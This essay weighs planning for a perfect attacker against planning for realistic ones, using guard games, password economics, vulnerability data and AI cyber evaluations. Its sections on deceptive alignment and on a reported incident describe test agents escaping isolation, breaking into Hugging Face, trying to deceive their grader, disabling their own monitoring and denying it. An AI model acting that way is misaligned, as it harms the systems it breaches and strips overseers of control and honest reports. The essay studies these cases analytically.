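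Gradient descent is not trying to harm anyone. A model that would pass every test and then turn on its developers may be possible, but it can do nothing unless training produces it. Shlegeris therefore thinks what matters about such models is "how common they are, not whether they exist at all". If half of the models that training might produce were safe, the developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one. If they reduced the share of dangerous models from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, they would cut the risk tenfold, even though dangerous models would still be possible.

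He applies this to a claim by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that there are more paths to "deceptive alignment" than to robust alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other aim. The claim compares how many models of each kind training can reach, so it does not require training to favour deception. A critic can answer it by arguing that the proportions are different.

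The risk also depends on how many models developers train. If each training run had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous model, a thousand runs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. This is still an ordinary risk calculation, in which every partial improvement lowers the risk.

### The complaint that critics invent the attacker

*Extreme Security*, a 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint about arguments over AI. It starts with the password "password", which is a bad choice because thieves try it, partly as a result of the tools and guides they happen to use. If some quirk of psychology guaranteed that no thief would ever think of it, it would be an excellent password. Similarly, someone who leaves a door unlocked and isn't robbed has lost nothing, even if a security expert might object.

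According to the post, most engineers shouldn't rely on such quirks. Relying on them means keeping the design secret, which violates Shannon's maxim. But the post gives examples of people who have to predict particular opponents because full protection would require giving up too much, such as high-frequency traders who leave known bugs in place to save a millisecond.

It then describes conversations in which somebody proposes a way to oversee an AI system and a critic called Bob imagines a system that would defeat it. One person proposes a tool that shows what the AI is aiming at, and Bob asks what would happen if the AI had altered itself so that its aim changed after the inspection. Another suggests having two AIs argue against each other, and Bob asks whether they might secretly collude. A third proposal is to use weaker AIs as research assistants, and Bob asks whether one of them might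 be hiding its strength.

Bob's AI always has exactly the abilities and motives needed to defeat the proposal. The post compares it to an "imaginary Evil Supervillain" who designs the system to pass its developers' checks. According to the post, Bob may have shown that a proposal is extremely risky, but if he claims that it will fail, he needs some explanation of how training would produce the mind he describes.

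This is a reasonable demand, and it is close to Shlegeris's point about gradient descent. But the post concedes that arguments based on how AI will probably be built are fragile, because nobody can be confident of the method in advance. According to the post, Bob's worries are more plausible if developers use layered reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful actions, and give many agents a chance to influence their own or each other's training, and less plausible if developers simply scale up models that predict text. Developers have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning, so this part of the reassurance is weaker than it was in 2022.

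### Selection without an enemy

A commenter on *Extreme Security* replied that developers could end up with Bob's AI without anyone designing it. Developers train models and reject those that fail their checks. The models that pass are either safe or unsafe in a way the checks happen to miss. Which kind is more common depends on how good the checks are and how rare safe models were to begin with.

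Suppose only 1 in 1,000 of the models that training might produce is safe, and the checks pass every safe model and 1 in 100 unsafe ones. Out of 100,000 models, the checks would pass all 100 safe ones and 999 unsafe ones, so about 91% of the models that passed would be unsafe. If 1 in 10 were safe instead, only about 8% of the models that passed would be unsafe. Herley's criminals had the same difficulty finding rare profitable victims with an imperfect test.

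The argument therefore depends on safe models being rare. The commenter thinks they are, because an AI with almost any aim has a reason to resist correction, and because a small error in its values could matter a great deal. These are reasons for concern, but they don't establish how rare safe models are, and gradient descent doesn't sample evenly from all possible models. Shlegeris would ask for better evidence about the proportion that are safe. The commenter has shown only that a model that looks designed to pass the checks may just be what remains after the checks removed the others.

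*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, a later LessWrong post, describes another way a system can act like an attacker without being one. Developers rely on assumptions such as "a model that we train to predict text won't learn to make long-term plans". Such an assumption is either true or false, and an attacker can't change that. But developers train a model to learn what is true, so if an assumption is false, a stronger learner is more likely to discover this, or something that follows from it. The developers would then be better off with a weaker learner, which the post treats as the sign of an adversarial situation.

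One of its examples is a laboratory experiment in which Michael Wade bred groups of insects and repeatedly selected groups with few adults. This favoured any trait that kept a group small. In some groups, the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae. Other groups developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs, which is something like the restraint in breeding one might have expected.

The post also describes a hypothetical case in which developers train an AI programmer more skilled than they are. They reward working code and penalise any security flaw they find. When the AI writes a program with a flaw they can't detect, they give the program full marks. This rewards the AI for writing flaws they can't detect, though nobody intended this and the AI need not have planned it.

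A reader objected that a system's ability to discover a false assumption isn't always what makes the assumption dangerous. A badly designed nuclear reactor can do great harm without understanding anything, and an intelligent system might notice that an assumption would fail in some future situation and do nothing about it, or even tell its developers. The objection is sound. A system that learns well is more likely to find the flaw, but something else has to make the system use it, as the reward does in the example of the AI programmer.

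Redwood Research has since published a more general version of the argument, the "behavioral selection model". According to this model, an AI will tend to have motives that make it behave in ways that get those motives selected. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) considers the possibility that such an AI would try to do well only in ways that somebody can check, and that its motives would change after release.

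Shlegeris's distinction still holds despite these replies, with one qualification. Gradient descent searches for whatever scores well, even though it is not an enemy. If developers run a check once, after training, and never use the result to choose or adjust a model, training cannot select for models that get past it. But if the check affects the reward, every round of training favours whatever passes, including work with faults the check misses. Developers who discard models until one passes are also searching, though much more slowly.

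### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability got round the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

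This investigation and OpenAI's account leave little doubt that the agents searched for ways past barriers. They mostly did so when they were stuck. Each agent had to break into a program using one specified flaw, and this was often impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

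Agents also used each other's failures as clues. Wijk and colleagues found that some risked failing their own tasks to tell the others how the scoring worked. Sharing information like this can make a slow search much faster, as in the kilobyte example. It also makes rare successes matter more, because a way past a barrier that only one agent in thousands would find becomes available to all of them once that agent posts it.

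The agents searched hard, but for the wrong thing. Many had already worked out the answer they were supposed to submit, by a forbidden method. They believed the scoring program would check their method, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. The program checked only the answer, so they could have passed days earlier.

OpenAI found that attempts to look for hidden files and test the limits of the available tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced these attempts, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the incident. This fits the view that gradient descent can produce a model that searches for flaws, even though gradient descent is not itself an adversary. Conditions after training also mattered. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in the public version of ChatGPT could reduce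 the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The agents' motives are much less clear. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had often written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but that few of them stopped. The agents frequently discussed how to evade automated security systems but very rarely how to avoid being noticed by people.

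The investigators used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. Almost all wanted to learn about the scoring program, and for about 60 this seemed to be the main reason. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, and they did much of their analysis with a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal its motive. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that models with different motives can behave almost identically in training and very differently afterwards.

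The motive affects which remedy will work. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. If the agents only wanted to pass the test, this should remove most of their reason to search. It may do less if they had developed a wider interest in gaining access. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed some interest in obtaining shared systems or passwords. Impossible tasks can't be the only cause, because in October two agents doing routine programming work weakened the systems that monitored them, and one then denied it, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

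## What it costs to plan for a perfect attacker

An attacker who looks for flaws may search badly. If so, a defender who prepared for the best possible search has paid for protection that the attacker never tests. Schneier complained that worst-case thinkers ignore such costs, but in simple cases a defender can calculate them.

Let L(d, a) be the loss when the defender follows plan d and the attacker does a. Minimax picks the plan whose largest possible loss is smallest. The main alternative is to minimise expected loss, which means giving each possible attacker action a probability P(a) and picking the plan with the smallest average loss, Σ P(a) L(d, a). How well this works depends on how accurate the probabilities are, which the defender doesn't need to estimate when using minimax.

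### One guard and two buildings

Suppose one guard protects two buildings, A and B, but can be at only one each night. An attack fails if the guard is at the targeted building. Otherwise it does 10 units of damage at A or 4 at B. The guard is at A with probability p, and the attacker knows p but not where the guard is tonight, just as Kerckhoffs's enemy has the apparatus but not the key.

The average loss is 10(1 − p) from an attack on A and 4p from an attack on B. A perfect attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, so it picks the target with the larger average loss. Raising p makes A safer and B more exposed, so the defender does best when the two losses are equal. Solving 10(1 − p) = 4p gives p = 10/14, or about 71%, and an expected loss of 2.86 whichever target is attacked. If the attacker could see the guard arrive, the defender's best plan would be to guard A every night and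 lose 4.

Now suppose the attacker hits B 80% of the time, whatever the guard does. Always guarding B loses 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 per attack on average. The minimax plan, which assumes a perfect attacker, still loses 2.86, or 0.86 more.

| Plan | Habitual attacker | Attacker who flips a coin | Perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 3.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Always guard B | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
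| Guard A with probability 10/14 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

The coin-flipper is no more skilful than the habitual attacker, but the defender needs the opposite plan against one. So the defender has to know which mistakes an attacker makes, not just that attackers make them.

If the attacker is perfect with probability q and habitual otherwise, always guarding B loses 10q + 2(1 − q) on average. This exceeds the minimax plan's loss of 2.86 once q is above about 11%. Below that threshold no plan beats always guarding B, and above it no plan beats minimax, so a compromise between the two doesn't help. Compared with always guarding B, minimax loses 0.86 more against the habitual attacker and 7.14 less against the perfect one.

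The defender also has to trust the 80% figure. If the habitual attacker hits B less than about 71% of the time, always guarding B is worse than minimax. If the estimate comes from only ten past attacks, eight of them on B, it could easily be too high, because an attacker who hits B 70% of the time would produce eight or more attacks on B in ten about 38% of the time. The same attacker would produce 80 or more in a hundred under 2% of the time, so the larger sample would be more reliable, provided the attacker's habits hadn't changed in the meantime.

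### Plans that depend on the attacker being perfect

The perfect attacker in this example wants to do as much damage as possible, but most thieves don't. Suppose A holds famous paintings that are hard to sell and B holds cash, so a successful raid on A is worth 2 to the thief and one on B is worth 4. The defender still loses 10 if A is raided and 4 if B is.

A thief who calculates perfectly will choose B as long as the guard is at A more than a third of the time. The defender can therefore put the guard at A on 34% of nights. The thief then expects 1.32 from A and 1.36 from B, so he chooses B, and the defender loses only 1.36 on average. But a thief who can't tell 1.32 from 1.36 might choose by flipping a coin. The defender would then lose an average of 6.6 on each raid on A and about 4.0 per raid overall, well above the maximum average loss of 2.86 under the minimax strategy.

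The defense now depends on the attacker being perfect. The defender could instead put the guard at A half the time. This raises the expected loss against a perfect thief to 2.0, but the thief now expects twice as much from B as from A, and so is less likely to choose A by mistake.

In what researchers call a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a plan and the attacker observes it before responding. *Effective solutions for real world Stackelberg games* (Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, 2009) points out that the standard methods for solving these games assume an attacker who responds optimally, whereas human attackers reason imperfectly and see only part of the defender's plan.

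### Experiments with human players

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested defences that allow for an attacker's mistakes and poor observation. To allow for mistakes, the defender assumes the attacker may choose any target that is nearly as good as the best one, and prepares for whichever of those would hurt most. To allow for poor observation, the defender takes into account that people who have seen little of a defender's routine tend to assume it covers every target about equally.

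The second allowance can reduce losses a lot. In the guard example, suppose the damage-seeking attacker's estimate lies halfway between the guard's true routine and an even split. If the guard is at A 92% of the time, the attacker believes it is 71%. A then looks slightly more rewarding than B (2.9 against 2.84), so he attacks A and causes an average loss of only 0.8. A perfect attacker would attack B and cause an average loss of 3.68. An attacker whose estimate lay only 40% of the way towards an even split would also attack B, so the defender has to judge the attacker's error quite precisely.

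In the experiments, 218 people played 2,960 games as attackers. The researchers based four sets of payoffs on security at Los Angeles International Airport, varied how much the players could observe, and compared six ways of planning the defence. The plan that combined both allowances earned the defender significantly more than plans from existing methods.

This is good evidence that a plan for a perfect attacker can do badly against people. It is weaker evidence about terrorists at an airport, who may spend months watching and have far more at stake than an experimental subject. The defender must also choose how large a mistake and how strong a bias to allow for in the attacker, and a poor choice could cancel the gain.

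Attackers also learn. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises existing models because they learn from past attacks but don't account for how attackers will adapt to their successes and failures. A habitual attacker who keeps finding the guard at B will probably soon break the habit. In the guard example, if the defender always guards B, each attack by a perfect attacker cancels the savings from about eight attacks by the habitual one.

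A defender can try to predict an attacker's mistakes or limit the losses they cause. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, moved from the first approach to the second. Its method, MATCH, bounds the defender's loss if the attacker departs from the best choice. The 2016 survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* calls MATCH the best algorithm up to 2013. So for a time the leading defence against imperfect attackers included no model of how people decide, which should make defenders cautious about psychological predictions.

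The usual way to predict an attacker's mistakes is quantal response, in which the attacker chooses each target with probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is the expected gain from attacking it. At λ = 0 every target is equally likely, and as λ grows the attacker gets closer to perfect. With λ = 0.3 in the original guard example, the best plan is to guard A about 82% of the time. The expected loss is then 2.70, about 5% less than under minimax, but a perfect attacker would raise the loss from the same plan to 3.28.

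*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger percentage gains from quantal response when defenders use decoys such as honeypots, fake systems set up to attract attackers. Across 144 scenarios in which the defender's assumptions were wrong, planning for an error-prone attacker beat planning for a perfect one by 46% to 175%. These are percentage changes in the defender's "utility", which depend on where the scale puts zero, so they can't be compared with the 5% above. They still support the general point that a plan tuned to a perfect attacker can be fragile.

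### A software defender trained on the worst case

Assuming a perfect attacker may have another drawback for defenders who learn by practice. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) trained software to protect a simulated network of 50 computers from ransomware. The attacking program won if it controlled more than 80% of the network, and the defending program won if it removed the attacker or held out for 500 turns. The defender could scan computers, make them harder to break into, or restore them to a clean state, but most of these actions were penalized because they disrupted the network's users.

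The researchers trained one defender against an attacker that saw only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and another against an attacker that saw everything the defender saw. After 3,000 training games, each defender played 500 games against each type of attacker. Both also played against a scripted attacker that neither had trained against.

The defender trained against the less informed attacker did better on average across the tests, although each defender did relatively well in the conditions it was trained in. Both handled the scripted attacker well. The pessimistic defender chose the action with the largest penalty, restoring a computer, about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for the other defender. During training it had learned to keep its losses small and stopped exploring strategies that could win, and longer training made it perform worse.

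Galinkin and colleagues call this the "price of pessimism", but it differs from the guard's loss. A true minimax plan may do badly against weak attackers, but by definition no other plan has a better worst case. If another defender also does better against strong attackers, the pessimistic defender probably never found the minimax plan. The fully informed attacker had also trained against the pessimistic defender, and an attacker trained against the other defender might have beaten that defender more often.

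The result still matters to anyone who trains defences this way, because practising against the strongest attacker does not necessarily produce the best defence, just as a beginner who plays chess only against a grandmaster may learn mainly how to delay defeat.

Their model also shows the cost of assuming that an attacker is present at all. Suppose an attacker on the network sets off an alert with probability p in each period, and harmless activity does so independently with probability q. If an attacker is present with probability μ, the chance of an alert is

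(1 − μ)q + μ(p + q − pq).

With invented values of p = 30%, q = 10% and μ = 1%, this comes to 10.27%. About 96% of those alerts occur when no attacker is there, so a defender who treats every alert as an attack will usually disrupt the network's users for nothing. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the real attacks would do.

### Passwords that are both too strong and too weak

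Extra security can also take a great deal of effort and achieve nothing, even against a capable attacker. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot show this for passwords in *Pushing on String*, which considers an administrator who has to protect a whole organisation.

An attacker who guesses passwords on a login page can make perhaps a million guesses (10⁶) per account before the attack becomes impractical. A thief who has copied the file of hashed passwords could try about 10¹⁴ guesses on each of a million accounts in four months, using a thousand graphics processors that each make ten billion guesses a second. A password that would take between 10⁶ and 10¹⁴ guesses to find is safe only from the login-page attack.

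Six random lowercase letters have about 3 × 10⁸ possibilities, and nine have about 5 × 10¹². The longer password is 17,576 times harder to guess, but both lie in the gap, so both withstand guessing at the login page and both are cracked if the password file leaks. Memorising the three extra letters gains the user almost nothing. A tenth letter brings the number of possibilities to about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, where the added length begins to improve security.

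Even if some users cross the gap, the organisation may be no better off, because an attacker who controls a few accounts can use them to obtain others, for example by sending convincing emails to colleagues. The article suggests that an attacker with 10% of an organisation's passwords probably has all the access they need, so extra strength in the other 90% no longer helps. At Carnegie Mellon University, which required at least eight characters from four character sets, an attacker could have guessed 48% of passwords within 10¹⁴ attempts. In another experiment, none of eight password policies kept the share guessed below 10%, even at 10¹¹ attempts.

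These thresholds are rough, but no plausible adjustment closes a gap of eight orders of magnitude. The chance of a successful attack falls gradually as passwords get stronger, and hardware has improved since the estimate was made. A user who reuses a password on another site may benefit from strength that is useless to the administrator. The 10% figure is a judgement based on a few large breaches, and a bank whose customers' accounts are separate could set it much higher.

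The administrator has better options, most of which users never notice. Limiting guesses on the login page and banning common passwords stops most online guessing. A hash function that takes 10,000 times as long to compute cuts the offline attacker's guesses from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁰. A hardware security module, like those banks used for their PIN keys, can make the stolen file useless, because nobody can check a guess without the device.

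Password files do leak, so the strong attacker is worth considering here, but the response that attacker justifies depends on who bears the burden. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, in *An Administrator’s Guide to Internet Password Research*, found that offline attacks are possible in much more limited circumstances than people generally believe, and in only a minority of recently reported breaches. That makes it hard to justify asking every user for more effort, but a single device that removes the threat may still be worth buying.

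### Rawls's and Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. He argued that they should make the worst position as good as possible. This rule, called maximin, is minimax expressed in gains instead of losses. Rawls thought the unusual features of this choice made maximin suitable, and he did not recommend the rule for decisions in general.

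In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) uses Rawls's conditions to say when precaution is reasonable. The people choosing must lack reliable probabilities, or have good reason to doubt the ones they have. They must care little about what they could gain above the minimum the cautious plan guarantees. And the alternatives must risk outcomes they can't accept.

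Gardiner thinks one can reasonably argue that climate change meets all three conditions. Nobody knew the probability of an abrupt change such as a shutdown of the ocean currents that warm the North Atlantic. Some possible outcomes were catastrophic. Stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2% of world production, which he considers small compared with a catastrophe. He adds that critics who attack precaution in practical disputes are often really arguing that the conditions don't hold.

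If the guard protects two shops and the losses are in thousands of pounds, the conditions mostly fail. The defender may doubt the probabilities, since ten past attacks are a poor basis for an estimate. But a loss of 10,000 pounds is painful but tolerable, and a saving of 0.86 on 2.86, or 30%, is worth having. The owner should gather better figures and minimise expected loss.

Suppose A holds something irreplaceable, so that its loss counts as 1,000 instead of 10. Minimax now puts the guard at A 99.6% of the time, for an expected loss of 3.98. An owner who minimises expected loss against the habitual attacker would guard A every night, because a 20% chance of losing 1,000 far outweighs any possible loss at B. The two rules nearly agree, and the owner would guard B instead only if confident that fewer than about 1 attack in 250 would be on A. An estimate that precise needs data on hundreds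 of past attacks or a very good theory of the attacker.

Minimax on average losses isn't quite cautious enough when a loss is irreversible. The guard would still leave A on 0.4% of nights, and if the attacker kept trying A, the chance of losing it would reach 55% after 200 attacks. Guarding A every night keeps it safe and adds at most 0.02 to the average loss per attack. An owner who can't accept the loss of A should therefore compare worst outcomes instead of averages. A shopkeeper can guard B until something goes wrong at A and then change the plan, but this owner would discover that the estimate was wrong only by losing A.

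Critics doubt that these conditions settle as much as Gardiner hopes. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* questions whether Rawls's psychological assumptions apply to rational people in general or only to a special case. It is certainly unusual to care little about gains, and a company that could spend the savings on other defences would not meet that condition. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's rule captures people's intuitions even about central environmental cases, and instead offers several different precautionary practices drawn from navigation. This seems a good reason not to use the conditions as a checklist, though it is no reason to ignore them.

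It also matters why a defender is cautious. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes people who decide pessimistically because they can't assign precise probabilities from people who give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they can. After a thousand more observations of a steady attacker, someone in the first group should be willing to guard B at the shops. Someone in the second group might accept every figure and still refuse to risk the loss of 10.

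Neither motive helps if the guaranteed minimum is intolerable. If both buildings hold something irreplaceable, one guard can't protect them both on the same night, and minimax only splits the risk between them. The owner needs to hire a second guard or move everything into one building.

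## How far real attackers fall short of the perfect one

The owner of the two shops would need records of many past attacks to know an attacker's habits well. Software defenders have more evidence, because researchers publish the flaws they find and security firms watch for attacks that use them. Attackers seem to ignore most of these flaws. But the record covers only attacks somebody noticed, and it mostly dates from before AI systems became good at finding and using flaws.

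### How many published flaws attackers use

In 2019 Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues looked at about 76,000 software flaws published between 2009 and 2018 and found evidence of attacks on 5.5% of them. Even a perfect attacker needs only one way in, so this low share doesn't prove that attackers are weak. But real attackers tend to reuse the same few flaws against everyone, instead of choosing whichever flaw each defender has left open, as a perfect attacker would.

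A company that can't fix everything at once can take advantage of this habit. Many companies used to set priorities by CVSS, which scores how serious a flaw is from 0 to 10 but doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will attack a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the industry body that publishes EPSS, compared the two systems using about 139,000 flaws and the attacks seen over 30 days in October 2023.

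| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws it covers | Share of fixes that stop a flaw under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS score of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The second rule requires about a twentieth of the work of the first and covers three quarters as many attacked flaws. It suits a company whose attackers try the same flaws on everyone. An attacker who targets one company in particular can look for the flaws it hasn't fixed, including the 37% of attacked flaws that the rule misses.

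The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a simpler list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA adds a flaw when it has reliable evidence of an attack and can recommend a clear remedy. Civilian federal agencies must then fix the flaw, usually within weeks. At the end of 2025 the list held roughly 1,500 flaws, about half a percent of all published flaws.

Defenders also have less time than they used to. The security firm Mandiant put the average time from the release of a fix to the first known attack at 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023. Another firm, VulnCheck, found that 32% of the flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2025 had been attacked on or before the day they were published. A company that waits for a flaw to appear on an official list before acting will often be too late.

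### Attacks that nobody counts

The estimates of 5.5% and half a percent differ mainly because they are based on different evidence and counting rules. Both leave out undetected attacks, as well as unpublished flaws that attackers know about. Recently published flaws may also be attacked later.

When defenders miss attacks, they misjudge who is attacking as well as how many flaws are attacked. Suppose that, out of 1,000 published flaws, criminals attack 50 noisily and spies attack another 20 quietly. If defenders notice 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, they will count 45 + 2 = 47 attacked flaws, or 4.7%, when the true share is 7%. That error is tolerable for most purposes. But spies account for 29% of the attacked flaws and only 4% of those counted, so a defender who relied on the count would greatly underestimate how skilled the attackers are.

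A prediction system trained on the same count would learn to recognise the flaws that easily detected criminals prefer. Anderson's study of British banks had the same weakness.

### How a threat model ages

A correct estimate of what likely attackers can do can become wrong if they obtain a more capable attacker's tools. The NSA wrote a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Windows, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Within weeks, somebody used it to spread WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted hospitals across England. The British and US governments blamed North Korea for the attack. Criminals also used EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. A hospital that had decided a year earlier that the NSA would never attack it was probably right, but it still had to defend itself against the NSA's tool.

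Systems also outlast the conditions their designers assumed. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes old equipment in the energy sector that nobody intended to connect to the internet. Its designers could reasonably ignore attackers in other countries, but that assumption no longer held once someone connected the equipment.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has forecast that AI tools for breaking into networks are "highly likely" to reach a wider range of states and other groups by 2027. By December 2026 it was advising organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Yet companies may use such an analysis to justify equipment they will keep for twenty years.

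### Encrypted messages and future quantum computers

Some defences have to hold against attackers who don't exist yet. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on problems that no ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the factors of very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could solve these problems. Nobody has built one that large, but an attacker can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists.

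The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test. Let X be the number of years a message must stay secret, Y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and Z the number of years until an attacker has a suitable quantum computer. If X + Y > Z, the attacker will be able to read some messages that must still be secret.

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 25 years, a hospital needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and a machine that can break the old encryption is 20 years away. The last record sent under the old encryption must stay secret until 33 years from now, 13 years after the machine arrives. Replacing the encryption overnight would protect only future records. A record sent four years ago must stay secret for another 21 years, so anyone who stored the encrypted copy will be able to use the machine to read it a year too early.

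The same machine is a less urgent threat to the digital signatures that prove who somebody is when they log in, because an attacker who learns to forge them in 20 years can't go back and log in today. A designer who can't replace everything at once should therefore usually start with whatever protects long-lived secrets. Kerckhoffs likewise judged military ciphers by the messages that had to stay secret longest.

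According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA said in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information so they can decrypt it later. Outsiders can't easily check this, since copying a message leaves no mark on it. But the NSA's own surveillance, which prompted RFC 7258, makes the claim easy to believe.

AI has made Z harder to estimate. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting some current encryption. Three government bodies, including the NSA and CISA, said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. CBS News adds that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had just announced a method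 that quantum computers could use even against post-quantum encryption, though an expert group considered such threats largely hypothetical.

This is a reason to replace encryption in a way that makes it easy to replace again. It is a poor reason to delay, because an attack understood for more than thirty years would break the older methods.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would release only to selected companies because the model was skilled at finding software flaws. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* reports Anthropic's claim that the model can find flaws the software's makers don't know about and turn them into working attacks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to find 271 flaws.

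Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), accepts that such models are very good at this, but he doubts that Mythos is unique, because a company called Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. He also thinks hinting at a model's powers without proving them is a good way to raise a company's value. These are fair reasons to look for evidence from outside Anthropic, but they are hardly reassuring, since a skill that cheaper models share is harder to keep from criminals.

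### AISI's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one of these networks, called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to gaining full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

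That network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI and the security company SpecterOps later built a harder network called Zero Energy.

| Results published in 2026 | Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
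| May | The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An improvement from three successes in ten to six could easily be luck, but the twelve straight successes in December are unlikely to be. Even a model with a 78% chance of success would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. But all twelve attacks were on the same network, Zero Energy, so they are strong evidence that the model can reliably break into that network and much weaker evidence about how many others it could break into.

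AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no route planted by its builders. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the models started on a machine with access to the network but no login details, and had to recover the hash of the main administrator's password in the company's research section. Windows often accepts such a hash in place of the password, so it is more useful to steal than a hash from Coral's file. The models devised and tested hypotheses, combined what they learned from different machines, and built their own tools.

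AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. The NCSC had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

Zorz also lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. One important Windows defence was off, and the machines lacked recent updates. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services.

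A misconfigured router also helped the models. It let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. This weakens the result as a test of a hardened network. But the mistake was accidental, and AISI's own review had missed it. Real networks contain mistakes like this, and Anderson's thieves exploited them.

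### The speed of improvement

AISI also measures progress with shorter tasks, which it rates by how long they would take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The time horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

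These estimates are rough. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they could not measure its limit. AISI also restricts how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the models can do. Even without an exact rate, an engineer who based a threat model on AISI's November 2025 estimate would have had to revise it within three months.

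### What still limits attackers

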